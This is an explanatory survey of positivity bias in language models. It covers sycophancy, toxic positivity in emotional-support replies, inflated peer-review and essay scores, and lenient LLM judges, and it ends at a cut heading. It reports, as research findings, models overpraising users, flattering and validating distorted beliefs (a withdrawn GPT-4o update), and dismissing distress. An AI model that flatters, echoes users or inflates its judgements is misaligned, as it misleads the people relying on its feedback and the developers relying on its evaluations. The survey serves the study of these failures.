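# Positivity bias in language model outputs and evaluations

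## What positivity bias is and how it differs from flattery and leniency

Positivity bias in a language model is a systematic tendency toward favourable content or verdicts, relative to a stated baseline such as human writing, human scores or known facts. It can appear in prose, when a model's stories or advice are more positive than what people write for the same task. It can also appear in judgements, when people use models to grade essays, review papers and check the output of other models.

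*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) reports a typical case. A user with the persona of a therapist gave a shallow defence of the morality of being a physician, arguing that "being there seems better than walking away." Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 called this a "strong, nuanced answer that most people would not arrive at naturally."

A single reply that overpraises a thin remark doesn't prove bias. Whether praise is excessive also depends on who receives it, since warm praise suits a five-year-old who gets a sum right but would be odd for an engineer. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore measure how far the praise in a reply exceeds what the quality of the contribution and the user's expected ability would warrant. On that measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 41.9% of its replies on moral reasoning and 0.3% of its replies on chemistry questions, so a single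 reply is a poor basis for judging the model. The standard is also partly a matter of taste. Two veteran schoolteachers who marked replies for excessive praise agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and somewhat less with the researchers.

### The human lean toward positive words

People have a positivity bias too. In 1969 Jerry Boucher and Charles Osgood proposed that people everywhere use positive words more often, and in more varied ways, than negative ones. They called this the Pollyanna hypothesis, after the cheerful heroine of a children's novel. Their evidence came from small cross-cultural studies.

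Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, tested the idea on a much larger scale. They took the most frequent words, about 100,000 in total, from 24 collections of text in 10 languages. The sources included books, news, Twitter, film subtitles and song lyrics. Native speakers rated how each word made them feel on a scale from 1 (saddest) through 5 (neutral) to 9 (happiest), with 50 ratings per word. In all 24 collections, the median word scored above 5. Rare words leaned positive nearly as much as common ones.

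The raters saw words in isolation, which limits what the result can show. Dodds and colleagues warn that the result does not mean every text is positive, and parts of *Moby Dick* score below neutral on their measure. In *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews*, Aithal and Tan (2021) report a reviewer's suggestion that raters may assume the most positive sense of a word when they see it without a sentence. If so, the method itself produces some of the effect.

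A program that imitated human text perfectly would probably be somewhat positive, so a positive average in a model's text is weak evidence of bias. The better test is whether the model's text is more positive than human writing of the same kind.

### How software scores tone

Researchers often answer that question with sentiment analysis, which automatically labels a text as positive, neutral or negative. The simplest tools count words from fixed lists of positive and negative terms. Others are classifiers trained on labelled examples, such as reviews with star ratings.

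Aithal and Tan found that negative reviews of restaurants, films, hotels, scientific papers and other things contain more positive words than negative ones. People write "not great" and "not convincing" instead of "bad". Only 11.3% of the positive words in these reviews directly followed a negation, but a trained classifier labelled about 65% of the sentences with positive words as negative, so a lot of the criticism uses positive words without directly negating them. Counting positive and negative words would therefore misclassify many of these complaints as mildly positive.

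Polite and promotional language can also distort sentiment scores. A hotel brochure and a rejection letter that thanks the applicant for a thoughtful submission are both full of pleasant words, but neither expresses optimism about how things will turn out. A classifier that has learned to link such words with five-star reviews may still mark both as positive. If models write more courteous or promotional prose than people do, a gap in sentiment scores may reflect only that difference in register.

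### Three baselines

The most direct baseline for positivity bias is what people write or decide when they do the same task. Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, define the bias as a more positive tone than that of human-written text, and their results show why the comparison has to be task by task. When they asked models to improve argumentative texts, the tone became much more positive on a set of short German texts but more negative on every English set.

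Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, had 18 models answer value-laden survey questions in the role of particular kinds of people, then compared the answers with those of real respondents. The models leaned slightly toward the kinder or more socially approved option, with an average win rate of 0.527, where 0.5 means parity with people. Emotional softening, one of the six categories, showed no clear shift (0.494).

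Measuring a model's bias against human answers misses any bias the humans share. Survey respondents also shade their answers toward what sounds respectable, and some teachers grade leniently, so a model that copies them exactly will show a bias of zero. The result also depends on which people are chosen for the comparison, since a model's advice might seem cheerful compared with that of anonymous forum users but ordinary compared with that of trained counsellors.

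This difficulty does not arise when the facts are known. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested LLM judges, language models that grade the output of other models, on feedback about 366 incorrect programs by high school students. The judges recognised more than 96% of the valid outputs (the true positive rate) but fewer than 25% of the invalid ones (the true negative rate). If 80 of 100 pieces of feedback were valid, a judge with rates of 96% and 25% would pass about 92 of them, including 15 of the 20 invalid ones, and still be right about 82 times in 100.

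Some questions, though, have no factual answer, such as what tone suits a condolence letter. Counting a judge's errors also doesn't show why it made them, because a judge that can't find a bug will pass the same work as one that is too generous. AFP's *ChatGPT gives high rank to meaningless sentences, sparking academic concern* (2026) describes one such case. Christoph Heilig, a researcher in Munich, found that OpenAI's GPT models gave high literary marks to near-nonsense such as "eschaton pooling in existential void". They consistently rated it above plainer text, so a bias toward literary-sounding vocabulary explains the result better than general generosity does.

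Mirrored questions need neither facts nor human data. The researcher asks about the good outcome and, separately, about the bad one, and checks whether the answers fit together. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, did this with 60 scenarios and 16 models, and scored each pair of percentages as

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)).

Cho and Koshiyama's score equals P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so it is positive when a model's two estimates add up to more than 100. They read a positive score as optimism and found one in 14 of the 16 models, but the formula does not quite support that reading, because swapping the two answers leaves the score unchanged. A model scores +10 whether it answers 70 for success and 40 for failure or 40 for success and 70 for failure. In their own breakdown, GPT-5.4-mini scored +13.1 with averages of about 57 for success and 56 for failure, which they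 describe as joint inflation rather than directional optimism. The score also misses consistent optimism, since a model that answers 80 for success and 20 for failure about an even chance scores zero.

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) used a mirrored design, which shows the direction of a bias. They asked models how it would feel to win or lose the same sum of money, on a scale from −50 to +50. Eight of nine post-trained models rated gains more strongly than equal losses, while people who did the same task rated the two about equally. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £6 to £12 at the very top of the scale, but losses of that size only about halfway from zero to the bottom. But when two of the models rated all the outcomes in a single prompt, the effect disappeared in one and reversed in the other.

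Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models tend to answer "no" to yes-or-no questions, whether "no" means agreement or disagreement. Such a model's answers will seem optimistic when someone asks whether a plan will fail and pessimistic when someone asks whether it will succeed.

### Sycophancy

In everyday English, "sycophancy" means flattery, usually insincere praise of someone powerful. In research on language models, it means shifting an answer toward what the particular user seems to believe or want. The usual explanation starts with how companies build assistants.

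Training on a very large body of writing teaches a base model only to predict text. Post-training turns it into an assistant. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains the base model on examples of ideal responses. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and training makes answers like the higher-rated ones more likely.

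Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an assistant on people's preferences. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual process, in which crowd-workers choose the better of several responses, a preference model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant is trained to score well with the preference model. If people like agreement or praise, the assistant can learn to give both. Whether RLHF explains positivity bias is a separate question that has to be tested by experiment. Marks and Vollberg found preliminary evidence that RLHF does not fully explain it, since a base model in their study already rated gains above losses.

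Sharma and colleagues also devised the test that best separates sycophancy from positivity bias, which holds the work fixed and varies what the user says about it. They first asked five assistants to comment on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems without giving an opinion. They then repeated the request with a line saying that the user really liked the text, really disliked it, had written it or had not written it. GPT-4 judged whether each new comment was more positive than the original. Comments were frequently more positive when the user liked or had written the text, and harsher when the user disliked it.

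If a panel of readers would give a poem 5 out of 10, an assistant that gives it 8 whatever the user says has a positivity bias but is not sycophantic. An assistant is sycophantic if it gives the poem 5 when the user is silent, 8 when the user loves it and 2 when the user hates it, though its scores are not inflated on average. Many real systems probably have both biases.

Positivity bias is hard to distinguish from flattery when the user doesn't say who wrote the text, because people mostly ask for comments on their own work. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) requires some cue from the user before it calls a response sycophantic, but the cue can be implicit, and sharing a poem might count. Testing the model on text presented as someone else's therefore helps separate the two, since any praise that remains is hard to explain as an attempt to please the author.

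The literature uses these terms more loosely. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates sycophantic agreement, such as agreeing with a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5, from sycophantic praise, meaning exaggerated compliments whether or not the user is right. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) links sycophancy to exam feedback that opened with "Good work" even when the student's answer was not correct. The fixed-work test classes such compliments as positivity bias unless they vary with the user's attitude.

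Positivity bias and sycophancy differ most clearly when the user is in despair. *CompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI companions, gives its lowest score on one scale to replies such as "you're right, you'll never find love", which are thoroughly sycophantic but not at all positive. An update to GPT-4o showed similar behaviour at scale in April 2025, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after release. OpenAI said the model flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and reinforced negative emotions. A developer who trains a model to stop echoing users could still end up with one that dismisses their troubles. *Safer for Whom?* (2026), which concerns conversations about eating disorders, treats these as separate failings and rates amplifying a distorted self-belief as high risk and dismissive positivity as medium risk.

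### Toxic positivity, incongruent positivity, leniency and score compression

Toxic positivity is an insistence on a cheerful outlook that denies or dismisses real distress. Psychologists mostly study it as an attitude or a way of coping. In *Incongruent Positivity*, Almajed and ALdayel (2025) focus on individual replies, and call a positive reply incongruent when it does not fit the distress it answers. Such a reply may be dismissive, minimizing or unrealistic. In one of their examples, a user who has failed a test three times and feels hopeless is told that with more self-belief "everything will magically work out". People write replies like this too, so they are evidence of positivity bias only when a model produces them more often than people do in the same conversations.

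Leniency and score compression concern grades. A lenient judge gives higher scores, or passes more work, than a reference judge does. A judge that compresses crowds its scores into a narrow part of the scale, so that good and bad work look alike. Here are invented scores out of 10 for four essays:

| Essay | Teacher | Lenient judge | Compressing judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 5 |
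| C | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| D | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Average | 5 | 7 | 5 |

If a lenient judge scores every essay two points higher than a teacher would, the gaps between essays stay the same, and subtracting two points from each score corrects them. A judge that compresses its scores might match the teacher's average but give the weakest essay two points too many and the strongest two too few. Subtracting the same amount from every score can't correct that. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) reports that several studies have found LLM judges pulling their scores toward the middle of the scale.

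The two habits look the same on weak work, where both judges give essay A a 4. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), LLM judges scored essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which marks essays out of 1,000. Their scores averaged 62 points above the human scores on the weakest fifth of essays and 216 points below them on the strongest fifth, so a test using only weak essays would have made the judges look lenient.

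## Comparisons of model text with human text

### Web pages and news

If models write more cheerfully than people do, the web should become more cheerful as AI text spreads. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, using 33 monthly samples of web pages from August 2022 to May 2025. They drew the samples from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages, aiming for 10,000 addresses a month with no more than one from any site. They kept the longest paragraph from each page if it was in English and had at least 100 words, then ran it through Pangram v3, a commercial program that estimates whether a person or a model wrote a text. By mid-2025, Pangram classified about 35% of new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

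A sentiment classifier scored the first 500 characters of each text. Pages that Pangram classified as wholly or partly AI-generated had an average positive score of 0.7042, while the other pages averaged 0.3400. If both averages held steady while the AI share rose from zero to 35%, the average for all new pages would rise from 0.34 to about 0.47. Months with more AI text tended to have a higher share of positive pages, with a correlation of 0.56. This correlation is weaker evidence than the difference in average scores because AI text became more common over the whole period, and anything else that grew during those years would also correlate with it.

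Pangram's mistakes probably don't explain the gap. It made no errors on texts of known origin longer than 50 words, although Dolezal and colleagues tested it on only 20 AI texts and 20 human texts for each range of lengths. Random errors would mix the two groups and make the gap look smaller. Errors would exaggerate the gap only if Pangram tended to misclassify cheerful human writing as AI text, which might happen with polished marketing copy.

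Genre is a bigger problem. A company that needs hundreds of product descriptions has an obvious reason to use a model, and product descriptions were positive long before ChatGPT. People writing about a bereavement on a personal blog have less reason to use one. Dolezal and colleagues compared all the AI pages with all the others, without matching them by genre, and their classifier was trained on tweets, which are not much like company websites. Their result shows that AI text on the web is more positive than other web text, but not that a model writes a more positive product page than a copywriter would.

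Of 303 US adults, 72% leaned towards agreeing that AI is making online writing feel "increasingly sanitized and artificially cheerful". But public opinion is a poor guide here, because even more people in the same project thought that AI was spreading factual errors and making writing styles more uniform, and Dolezal and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence of either.

Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2024) compared human and model text within one genre in *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*. They collected 13,371 *New York Times* articles and had six models continue from each headline and the first three words of the opening paragraph. The journalists' paragraphs expressed more fear and disgust and less joy than the models'. All six were base models, so training as an assistant can't have caused the difference.

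The comparison is not quite even because the journalists knew the whole story, while the models were given only a headline. A model that isn't given the death toll of a flood may write a less fearful paragraph for that reason alone.

### Stories

In fiction, researchers can compare what happens to the characters as well as the words on the page, which makes the result less dependent on sentiment scores. Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, took 819 plot summaries of recent English-language films from Wikipedia, leaving out the best-known films. They had GPT-4 write a counterpart to each one from its genre, a reworded title and the opening situation. Annotators with a background in English or story analysis then sorted 440 of the summaries into seven types of story arc. The differences were large for these three:

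| Story arc | Human plots | GPT-4 plots |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual fall | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Fall, rise, then a final fall | 9.3% | 1.7% |
| Gradual rise | 4.4% | 13.0% |

The two falling arcs together made up almost a quarter of the human plots and 3% of GPT-4's. More than half of GPT-4's plots followed one pattern, in which the hero gets into trouble and finds a way out. This was also the most common pattern among the human plots, so GPT-4's plots exaggerated a preference film-makers already have.

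GPT-4 also placed the major setback and the climax earlier than the human writers did, which left less of the story for things to go wrong. The protagonists' moods differed most in the second half. This measurement is weaker than the comparison of arcs because GPT-4 chose the adjectives describing how each protagonist felt, including in its own stories. The happy endings seem to be partly a default, since the plots became 45% more diverse when Tian and colleagues added story arcs to the prompt.

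That study used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (Nonaka and Perry, 2025) found a similar positive lean in four later models, using a method that needs no human readers. It compared about 250 science-fiction stories from each model with 168 human ones from Project Gutenberg, a free online library.

Their program divided each story into about a hundred short passages, and a classifier marked each passage as positive or negative. The program then linked every pair of characters who appeared in the same passage. A link counted as +1 if the passages that the pair shared were positive on balance, and −1 if they were negative. If the average link in a story is *w*, the share of positive links is (1 + *w*)/2, which gives the last column here:

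| Writer | Average link | Positive links |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.659 | 83% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.374 | 69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.312 | 66% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.235 | 62% |
| Human authors | −0.061 | 47% |

The method measures the mood of scenes more than the quality of friendships. Two devoted friends trapped on a burning spaceship would get a negative link. The human baseline is also odd. Project Gutenberg consists mostly of works whose copyright has expired, so the models were compared with science fiction from several generations ago, and stories from a modern magazine might give a different figure. Nonaka and Perry also dropped stories with few characters or few links between them, which removed about a third of their 255 human stories and hardly any of the models'. The differences among the models are perhaps more informative, because they all worked from the same template. GPT-4o's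 stories were far more positive than GPT-4o mini's.

Models that default to positivity can also leave out much of their subject. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, describes a study of stories that ChatGPT and Gemini wrote about noncitizens. Both systems repeatedly used a hero's journey that favoured economic assimilation and positive feelings, and gave little space to trauma or irregular migration status.

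There is good evidence about suspense in stories by more recent models. In *Spoiler Alert*, Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied stories by the top ten models on a creative-writing leaderboard, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They stopped each story after every sentence and had another model write 100 guesses at the ending. In the last fifth of the models' stories, 21.5% of the guesses were wrong, compared with 60.7% for short stories from the *New Yorker*. Two collections of amateur stories were closer to the models' stories, with 31.1% and 37.5% of guesses wrong.

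This fits the early climaxes that Tian and colleagues found, but it does not measure positivity. A predictable story scores the same whether it ends happily or unhappily. The newer models resolve their plots earlier than professional fiction does, but it is unclear whether they still avoid unhappy endings.

### Summaries

A summary can be compared with its source, since the two should have roughly the same tone. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, found that models changed the sentiment of the source in 26.42% of cases. This is a high rate, since people often ask models to shorten texts such as news reports and product reviews. But the figure includes changes in every direction, such as from positive to neutral, so by itself it is not evidence of positivity bias.

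An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), gives the directions for four models. Each model summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews, and GPT-4o-mini labelled every source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. Adding up the published shifts gives the share of summaries that moved each way:

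| Model | Reviews, more positive | Reviews, more negative | News, more positive | News, more negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.9% | 8.1% | 14.2% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.5% | 8.0% | 11.6% | 10.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.6% | 7.3% | 12.0% | 10.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 10.7% | 23.8% | 16.4% | 9.8% |

News summaries leaned slightly positive. Review summaries were about as likely to be less positive than their sources as more positive, except for Phi-3-mini's, which were mostly less positive. Much of the change was toward neutral, most often from positive in reviews and from negative in news, as one would expect if summaries lose some of the feeling in their sources, whether positive or negative.

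Complete reversals were rarer and did lean positive. All four models turned negative reviews positive (1.4% to 2.2% of summaries) more often than they turned positive reviews negative (0.2% to 1.8%). These reversals are the cases most likely to mislead a shopper. They are relevant to the study's best-known result, that people are 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself.

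UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports an experiment in which 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or model summaries of those reviews. Readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for readers of the originals. This is a difference of 32 percentage points, or about 62% in relative terms.

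But the researchers chose examples with extreme changes of framing, such as from negative to positive, so their experiment shows how strongly a badly distorted summary can affect a reader's stated intentions. It didn't test ordinary summaries, whose effect must be much smaller if only about one review summary in fifty turns a complaint into praise.

Quan and Shen (2026), in *Soft Deception by Design*, found a clearer positive lean in summaries shown to the public. They compared TripAdvisor's AI summaries for 905 hotels in 21 US cities with 96,630 guest reviews, using VADER, a word-list tool that scores sentiment from −1 to +1. The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71.

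Part of that gap may arise because an accurate summary can score well above the average of the reviews it summarizes. Suppose four of a hotel's five guests write reviews that score 0.95, and the fifth writes one that scores −0.25. The average is 0.71. A fair summary would describe what the four guests liked and mention the fifth guest's complaint. VADER could easily give that summary 0.94, because it adds up the scores of the words and most of them would be positive.

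The results for poorly rated hotels are harder to explain in this way. The gap was widest for hotels with about 2.5 to 3 stars, at up to 0.45, and it was also wider for hotels with few reviews. Some widening is inevitable, since a summary can't score much higher than reviews that already score 0.9. But a fair summary of a hotel that many guests disliked should include many complaints and score lower as a result. A better test would have people read the summaries of these hotels and check which complaints are missing.

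### Emotional support

Almajed and ALdayel counted how often people and a model respond to distress with positive replies that don't fit it. They collected 745 posts from Reddit, each with its highest-ranked human reply, and had Meta's Llama 3.2 1B Instruct write another reply to each post. They classed 379 posts from forums on stress and grief as severe, and 366 from advice forums as mild. Two trained annotators marked whether each reply was dismissive, minimizing or unrealistic, and a reply could be more than one of these or none. "Stop overthinking, try taking a deep breath and move on" is one of the paper's examples of a dismissive reply. A minimizing reply plays the problem down with generic advice, such as telling a burned-out student to drink more water.

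The model did worse than people on the severe posts. The annotators marked 15.4% of its replies as dismissive, compared with 7.0% of the human replies (roughly 58 replies against 27). They also marked somewhat more of the model's replies as minimizing (33.0% against 26.8%). On the mild posts, people minimized more, in 56.8% of replies compared with the model's 19.4%. Unrealistic replies never exceeded 2.1% for either the model or people, on mild or severe posts.

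The annotators also chose which of the two replies to each post offered more emotional relief, without knowing which came from the model. They preferred the model's reply for 65.8% of the mild posts and the human reply for 50.1% of the severe ones. For about a fifth of the severe posts, they thought neither reply offered any relief.

A model with 1 billion parameters is very small by current standards, so these results are a poor guide to the assistants most people use. The comparison also favors the human replies, since other Reddit users had voted them to the top. The annotators agreed only weakly on the severe posts, where the model looked worse (a kappa of 0.31, compared with 0.88 on the mild posts).

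Some of the published percentages also can't be right. According to the paper, 56.8% of the human replies to mild posts were minimizing and 64.2% had none of the three faults. Those shares add up to 121%, although no reply can belong to both groups. The four labels for the model's replies to severe posts add up to only 68.9%, although every reply should have at least one. An appendix gives the 64.2% as the share for human replies to severe posts, which fits much better. The appendix also reports a highly significant difference (p below 10⁻¹⁴) between how often people were unrealistic about mild problems and about severe ones, but the percentages in the main text amount to about four and two replies, respectively. The percentages need correcting, though the finding on dismissive replies may well still hold afterward.

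Almajed and ALdayel then tested whether training on emotional conversations would help. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Mistral-7B on 1,047 exchanges in which the supporter reacted with strong emotion, and separate copies on 1,047 exchanges with little or no emotional reaction. Training on the strong reactions increased minimizing, which reached 62.1% of Mistral's replies to mild posts and 53.4% of Llama's replies to severe ones. The copies trained on weak reactions gave more replies without any of the three faults. If this is correct, a model that learns to sound warmer may offer more stock reassurance.

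The automatic classifier that labeled the replies in this experiment was inaccurate. When Almajed and ALdayel checked it against human labels, it wrongly marked 88.9% of the non-minimizing replies as minimizing and missed 60% of the dismissive ones. Their finding that dismissive replies stayed below 5% after training therefore means little. The same classifier labeled the replies from both sets of copies, so the difference between the sets is somewhat more credible than the percentages themselves. Even so, the result is a reason to repeat the experiment with human annotators, not to avoid emotional training data.

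Mental health professionals have described the same problem in conversations with a larger model. In *Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot on GPT-4 with the help of five professionals. In cognitive restructuring, a technique from cognitive behavioural therapy, a client identifies a distressing thought, weighs the evidence for it and looks for a more balanced one. Nineteen people aged 18 to 23 used the chatbot, and four other professionals reviewed the conversations.

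All four reviewers praised the way the chatbot acknowledged users' feelings, but several also saw toxic positivity. In one conversation, the chatbot asked for evidence against a negative thought and replied "That's a great example!" when the user had barely given one. In another, it stayed so upbeat about other people's unkindness that a reviewer said, "It can feel almost invalidating." The chatbot seemed to use such phrases most when users gave it very little to respond to. One reviewer worried that "great" sounds like a grade, and that a client who hears it once may wonder what it means if the chatbot doesn't say it the next time.

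Wang and colleagues collected these remarks without counting how often the problem occurred, and no human therapist held the same conversations for comparison. The users had moderate symptoms at most, because the researchers excluded anyone in severe distress. Some of the cheerfulness may come from the technique and the prompt, since the chatbot's task was to help people replace negative thoughts. The chatbot sometimes tried to change feelings that needed no correction, and one reviewer saw it challenge a user's anger at another person when the anger seemed healthy.

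## How models score papers, essays and other models' answers

### Peer review

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, publishes the reviews and scores that experts give to submitted papers, so researchers can ask a model to review the same papers and compare the results.

Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, did this for 50 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, using the versions that the human reviewers had read. The human scores averaged 4.3. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 6.8, while Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL both averaged 7.9. The gap between accepted and rejected papers shows how much information the scores contained:

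| Reviewer | 21 accepted papers | 29 rejected papers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 5.18 | 3.65 | +1.53 |
| GPT-5 | 7.29 | 6.41 | +0.87 |
| Qwen3-VL | 7.95 | 7.86 | +0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.00 | 8.03 | −0.03 |

GPT-5's scores were too high, but they still helped to rank the papers, since they had a correlation of 0.62 with the average human score. Llama gave nearly every paper an 8, so no adjustment could make its scores useful. The comparison somewhat favors the humans, because the conference used their scores to make its decisions.

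GPT-5 gave high scores even though its reviews raised a median of 36 separate concerns, compared with 11 in the human reviews. Llama's reviews were more effusive. Phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution" appeared in 47 of its 50 reviews, compared with 44 of 192 human reviews.

The models and the humans also used different scales, but the inflation remains when the scores are converted into the verdicts they stood for. Fichtl and colleagues gave the models a scale from 1 to 10 on which 5 meant a borderline accept, 7 an accept and 8 a strong accept. ICLR's reviewers had to choose from 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, with 4 just below the acceptance threshold and 6 just above it. The average human verdict was just below the threshold, while GPT-5 put even the rejected papers between a weak accept and an accept.

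Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, got quite different results from the same conference. They used ICLR's own scale and 300 papers on similar topics, divided equally among rejected papers, papers accepted as posters and papers accepted as talks ("orals"), the most selective category. These are the median scores:

| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
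|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (average for each paper) | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

GPT-5.4's and Claude's scores did not differ significantly from the human scores for rejected papers or posters, but were lower for orals. Google's Gemini gave higher scores in all three categories, and gave 16 of the 100 rejected papers an 8, which means "accept, good paper". None of the three models distinguished orals from posters, and none ever gave a 0 or a 10.

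Some of the harshness on orals probably comes from how the conference chose them. A paper is more likely to become an oral if its reviewers happen to like it more than most experts would, so a new reviewer should score it a little lower on average. For the same reason, a new reviewer should score rejected papers a little higher on average. GPT-5.4 and Claude didn't, so they show no sign of leniency on rejected papers.

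The mix of papers can't explain why the two studies disagree, because they disagree even when only rejected papers are counted. GPT-5 gave these an average of 6.41, while GPT-5.4's median was 4. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez probably used revised versions of the papers, since they had to remove decisions from the files, but revisions should have raised the scores. The remaining explanations are the models and the prompts. ICLR's scale has no 5 or 7, so a model has to rate a borderline paper either "marginally below" or "marginally above" the threshold. Fichtl and colleagues also had the models write each review one field at a time, with the overall score near the end. Neither study tried the other's prompt, so it isn't clear how much these differences mattered. The choice of model clearly matters, since Gemini's medians were two points above those of GPT-5.4 and Claude with identical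 instructions.

Reviewers already use models to help write real reviews. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three conferences. They counted a review as LLM-assisted if its vocabulary suggested that a model had written more than 15% of it. For ICLR papers, they used the score from one human review as a measure of quality and compared the other reviews. When that score was 3 or less, the LLM-assisted reviews averaged 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the remaining human reviews. The gap disappeared for better papers.

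When GPT-4o wrote the whole review, it gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7. Reviewers who use models therefore seem to remove most of the inflation, perhaps because they choose the score themselves and use the model only for the writing. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) also found that GPT-4o and other models of its generation wrote more favourable reviews than humans did, even though the prompts included the human decision.

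GPT-4o was much stricter when it wrote metareviews. At ICLR, a senior researcher reads all the reviews of a paper and writes a metareview recommending a decision. Sharma, Joachims and Dean had GPT-4o do this for 230 papers, based on each paper's reviews. It recommended accepting 44, while the conference had accepted 107. The same model was generous when it read papers rather than reviews, so a general tendency to approve can't be the whole explanation.

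### Essays and exam answers

Essay scores are less often inflated. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) had 18 open-weight models score 1,000 essays by US students in grades 6 to 10, which human raters had scored from 1 to 6. Twelve of the models gave lower scores than the humans on average. The average error ranged from −0.49 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to +0.28 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while DeepSeek's smaller V4-Flash was almost neutral at −0.04.

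All 18 models compressed the scale, scoring the weakest essays higher than humans did and the best essays lower. Essays that humans gave a 1 received an average of 2.15 from the models, and essays that humans gave a 6 received 4.00. Kimi-K2.6 also compressed its scores, although its average error was only −0.01.

The models' scores moved toward the middle much more than a second human rater's would be expected to. Some movement is inevitable, because a rater who gives an essay a 6 is sometimes being generous, and a second rater would often give it less. Human raters of these essays agree at about 0.745 on quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. If that figure is treated as a correlation, a second human would average roughly 5.2 on essays the first scored 6, and 1.5 on essays the first scored 1.

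The models' scores were also less closely tied to length. Human scores had a correlation of 0.73 with word count, compared with 0.42 for the median model. The median model scored the shortest fifth of essays 0.52 points higher than humans did and the longest fifth 0.78 points lower. It's debatable whether this is an error by the models. Rangel and Davalos suggest that a model that gives length less weight may be following the rubric more closely.

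Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, found that five older open-weight models mostly scored essays harshly. The best of them, Llama 3.1 70B, scored essays by English learners more than a full point below human raters for grammar, on a scale from 1 to 5, but only 0.12 points below for cohesion. The prompt left out that the writers were still learning English, which human raters may have taken into account. On US school essays from the same collection that Rangel and Davalos used, the model's average error shrank from −0.39 to −0.05 when the prompt included the full rubric.

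In Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues' *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025), a human grader also scored models' essay answers on a mock exam for financial analysts higher than GPT-4.1 did, by 5.6 points on average. But the study used only one human grader, and GPT-4.1 may have given lower scores because its prompt told it not to give subjective partial credit.

### Checking other models' answers

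Developers often want a verdict of valid or invalid instead of a grade. A judge with a high true positive rate (TPR) and a low true negative rate (TNR), like most of the 14 that checked programming feedback in *Beyond Consensus*, can make a poor model look good. If *g* is the share of a model's outputs that are really valid, the share that the judge passes is

P = g × TPR + (1 − g) × (1 − TNR).

Suppose a model is right half the time and the judge's rates are 0.96 and 0.25. Then

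P = 0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.855,

and the model appears to be right 85.5% of the time. A model that was always wrong would still get 75%, and a perfect one would get 96%, so this judge fits every possible level of quality into 21 percentage points.

A developer who knows the judge's two rates can reverse the calculation:

g = (P − (1 − TNR)) / (TPR + TNR − 1) = (0.855 − 0.75) / 0.21 = 0.5.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen on estimating how common something is from an imperfect test. The correction works badly if the developer is unsure of the judge's rates. If the true negative rate were 0.20, the same 85.5% would imply that 34% of the outputs were valid, and if it were 0.30, the answer would be 60%. Measuring that rate precisely requires many human-labeled invalid outputs, which are scarce when a model is usually right.

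### Generosity or missed errors

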